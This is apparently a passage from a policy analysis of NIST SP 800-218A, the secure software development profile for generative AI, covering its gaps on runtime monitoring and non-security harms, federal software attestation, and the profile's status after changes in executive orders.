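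The reason is valid but incomplete. The order asked for development practices, and the SSDF is for organizations that make or buy software, but the SSDF's fourth group of practices, Respond to Vulnerabilities, extends past release. NIST also went beyond SSDF 1.1 elsewhere in the profile by adding a whole practice on training data. It could have added tasks on runtime controls without abandoning the framework, at least for developers who run their own models.

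The profile's fourth group does include some monitoring. Under the original task RV.1.1, a software producer gathers reports of possible vulnerabilities from customers, users and public sources. NIST's first AI recommendation for this task is much broader: "Log, monitor, and analyze all inputs and outputs for AI models". The task has high priority. Under PW.5.1, NIST also recommends validating all inputs and outputs and cleaning up or discarding any with problems. A developer who followed these recommendations would have a good part of what Beveridge wanted.

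NIST does not say who should do the monitoring described in RV.1.1. A developer that hosts its own model can record what customers send to it. If a hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees none of the inputs. The hospital is then operating an AI system, which is out of scope.

NIST refers readers of RV.1.1 to PO.5.3, a task that is not in SSDF 1.1, for more on monitoring. But PO.5.3 covers only "software development environments", the computers on which developers build, train and test. NIST recommends continuously monitoring every component there that hosts a model, its weights or its training data, with alerts when activity passes a risk threshold. This could detect an employee copying weights or an intruder interfering with training, but it would not detect a prompt injection against a customer's chatbot, which happens on another system after the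 developer has released the model.

NIST narrowed at least one entry between April and July. According to OpenPolicy's copy of the April draft, NIST recommended under PO.5.1 that organizations "monitor, track, and limit resource usage and rates for AI model users". NIST added "during model development" in the final version. Such limits are most useful after release, as a defense against model theft.

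OpenPolicy, by contrast, had asked NIST in its June 2024 comment to address risks beyond the development life cycle and to emphasize continuous monitoring, including real-time alerts. It even described secure deployment and operation as an aim of SP 800-218A. OpenPolicy named HiddenLayer among the companies it works with, so its comment is not independent support for Beveridge's request.

NIST has since taken up deployed systems in other projects. The closest to Beveridge's request is a set of control overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology or setting. In an August concept paper, NIST (2025) proposed five AI overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools), groups of agents, and AI developers.

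The overlays will draw on SP 800-218A, according to NIST's web page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The page is older than its current title. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October but did not change its earlier publications. At that point the only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The page had no overlay text yet for the generative models that the workshop had discussed.

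A second project, the Cyber AI Profile, is for organizations' security teams. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST discussed a preliminary draft at a workshop on January 14, 2026. Its slides from that day, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), list a full public draft and another workshop as steps before the final version. They also summarize earlier working sessions, where participants complained of "unclear ownership for managing AI risk". Beveridge had described much the same problem two years before.

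That January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public how to secure AI agents. The most common answer was to extend existing guidance, including SP 800-218A, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both spoken at the 2024 workshop, were among those that gave this answer. Adding agents to SP 800-218A would reopen the question of scope, because much of what can go wrong with an agent happens while it is running.

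### Harms beyond cybersecurity

The unsigned presentation, probably OpenAI's, listed misuse and disinformation among the risks of large models. The executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models gave NIST some reason to consider these risks, even though a model that helps a customer do harm may have no vulnerability as the SSDF defines the term.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge as "a limitation" that the SSDF and the profile address only cybersecurity risk. They say organizations should also manage other risks, such as those involving data privacy, intellectual property and bias. They refer readers to seven other NIST resources, including the AI Risk Management Framework, its profile for generative AI, and publications on bias and privacy.

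They do not defend the limit any further, but a reasonable defense is that NIST's companion drafts already covered synthetic content and the wider risks of generative AI. Covering those subjects in the SSDF profile too would have risked giving developers two sets of advice.

A developer can therefore follow every entry in the profile and still release a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks. Protecting the weights makes it harder for a thief to misuse the model, but does nothing to prevent misuse by a paying customer.

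The limit is also less clear than it sounds. Developers check their data for bias under PW.3.1, a risk that Booth and colleagues assign to other guidance. They also consider "unwanted content in inputs and outputs" when they model threats under PW.1.1, and the introduction mentions queries crafted to produce objectionable output. NIST therefore seems to treat some harmful output as a security matter when an attacker provokes it, without saying how to treat the same output when a user requests it.

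At least one commenter, OpenPolicy, wanted NIST to deal with other harms more directly. It asked for separate methods of testing for cybersecurity threats and for "non-security harms" such as bias and discrimination. NIST also lists submissions dated June 2, 2024, from Conjecture, a London company that works on keeping AI systems controllable, and Control AI, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The list does not summarize their comments, so it does not show whether either objected to the narrow scope, as might be expected from their work. NIST records that both also commented that day on its plan for international AI standards, so their interest extended beyond secure software.

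NIST took up misuse in a different document, NIST AI 800-1, which covers how developers can anticipate, measure and reduce the misuse of their models. This is the guidance that most directly responds to the unsigned presentation. NIST dates the first draft to July 2024, the month it published the final SSDF profile, and the second to January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. In October 2026, more than two years after the first draft, NIST still called the document a draft on its overlays page.

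More recently, NIST has considered security and other harms together. In November 2026 it published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to the agency's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It identifies areas for future work, including collecting evidence and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do after an incident. NIST has yet to turn these workshop findings into guidance.

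### Federal purchasing

SP 800-218A is voluntary, so its effect on a company may depend on whether customers require the company to follow it. The US government is a very large customer, and in January 2024 it was about to require its suppliers to follow the SSDF.

The demand originated with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a product that many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then required agencies to obtain a declaration from the producer before using certain third-party software, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains.

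CISA developed a common form for these declarations, in which each producer attested to its own use of a subset of SSDF practices. The process took effect across the government in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

At the workshop, Spring and Stanley wrote that changes to the SSDF for generative AI "should be incorporated into the Common Form Update". Kevin Stine of NIST was more tentative, saying that the work could eventually lead to updates to the SSDF for procurement purposes, Friedman reported the next day. If CISA had added AI practices to the form, voluntary advice could have become a condition of doing business with the government. For example, a company selling a language model to an agency might have had to declare that it restricted access to the weights.

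There is no public evidence that CISA did so. The timing was poor because the comment period on the form had closed on December 18, 2023, a month before the workshop and seven months before NIST finished the profile. The profile's many optional entries would also have been hard to turn into declarations, so CISA would have had to choose a few firm requirements, as it had done with the SSDF.

Booth and colleagues suggest agreements between buyers and suppliers, which can also specify how each party will attest that it has done its part. These agreements offer a private alternative to a government form, but only for a buyer with enough bargaining power to get the agreement signed.

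The government-wide requirement lasted less than two years. On January 23, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the two memoranda behind it. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set security policies that match its own risks, but using the form is optional.

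Not everyone in the industry shared Vought's view of the form. Steve Lipner, who directs the software security association SAFECode, wrote that his group had not found the declarations "especially burdensome". In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he said SAFECode's main concern was that they covered only part of the SSDF. He was thinking of companies with mature security programs, which would already meet the requirements and have the evidence to show it. A small supplier might have found the form harder.

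Vought did not mention AI in the memorandum. He listed the SSDF among the resources agencies can consult, but not SP 800-218A. Agencies can still put AI practices into their own contracts, and no longer have to wait for CISA to revise a form. But AI companies could face different demands from different agencies, the kind of inconsistency CISA had wanted to avoid.

### The profile after Executive Order 14110

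President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In another order that month, he told three senior advisers to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked one. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces the instruction, which covers SP 800-218A.

The profile by Booth and colleagues has nevertheless stayed in place. In May 2026, its NIST web page showed no withdrawal notice. That January, NIST had listed it among its current cybersecurity work on AI, and Booth had represented it on a panel at the Cyber AI Profile workshop. NIST issued the profile under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a legal basis that Trump's revocation of the order did not affect. The definition of a dual-use foundation model comes from the revoked order, but NIST had copied it into the profile's glossary, so readers can still tell which models the term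 covers.

The age of the underlying framework may be a greater practical problem. In June 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which called for an update to the SSDF. NIST took comments on the resulting draft of version 1.2 until January 30, 2026. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) adds two practices, PO.6 on improving over time and PS.4 on robust and reliable updates. According to the executive summary, the framework applies to any type of software, regardless of technology. Neither the summary nor the note to reviewers mentions AI, although Booth and Ogata had both worked on the AI profile.

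SP 800-218A supplements version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific advice for either new practice. The gap matters most for PS.4 because, as Ryland had pointed out, retraining is costly.
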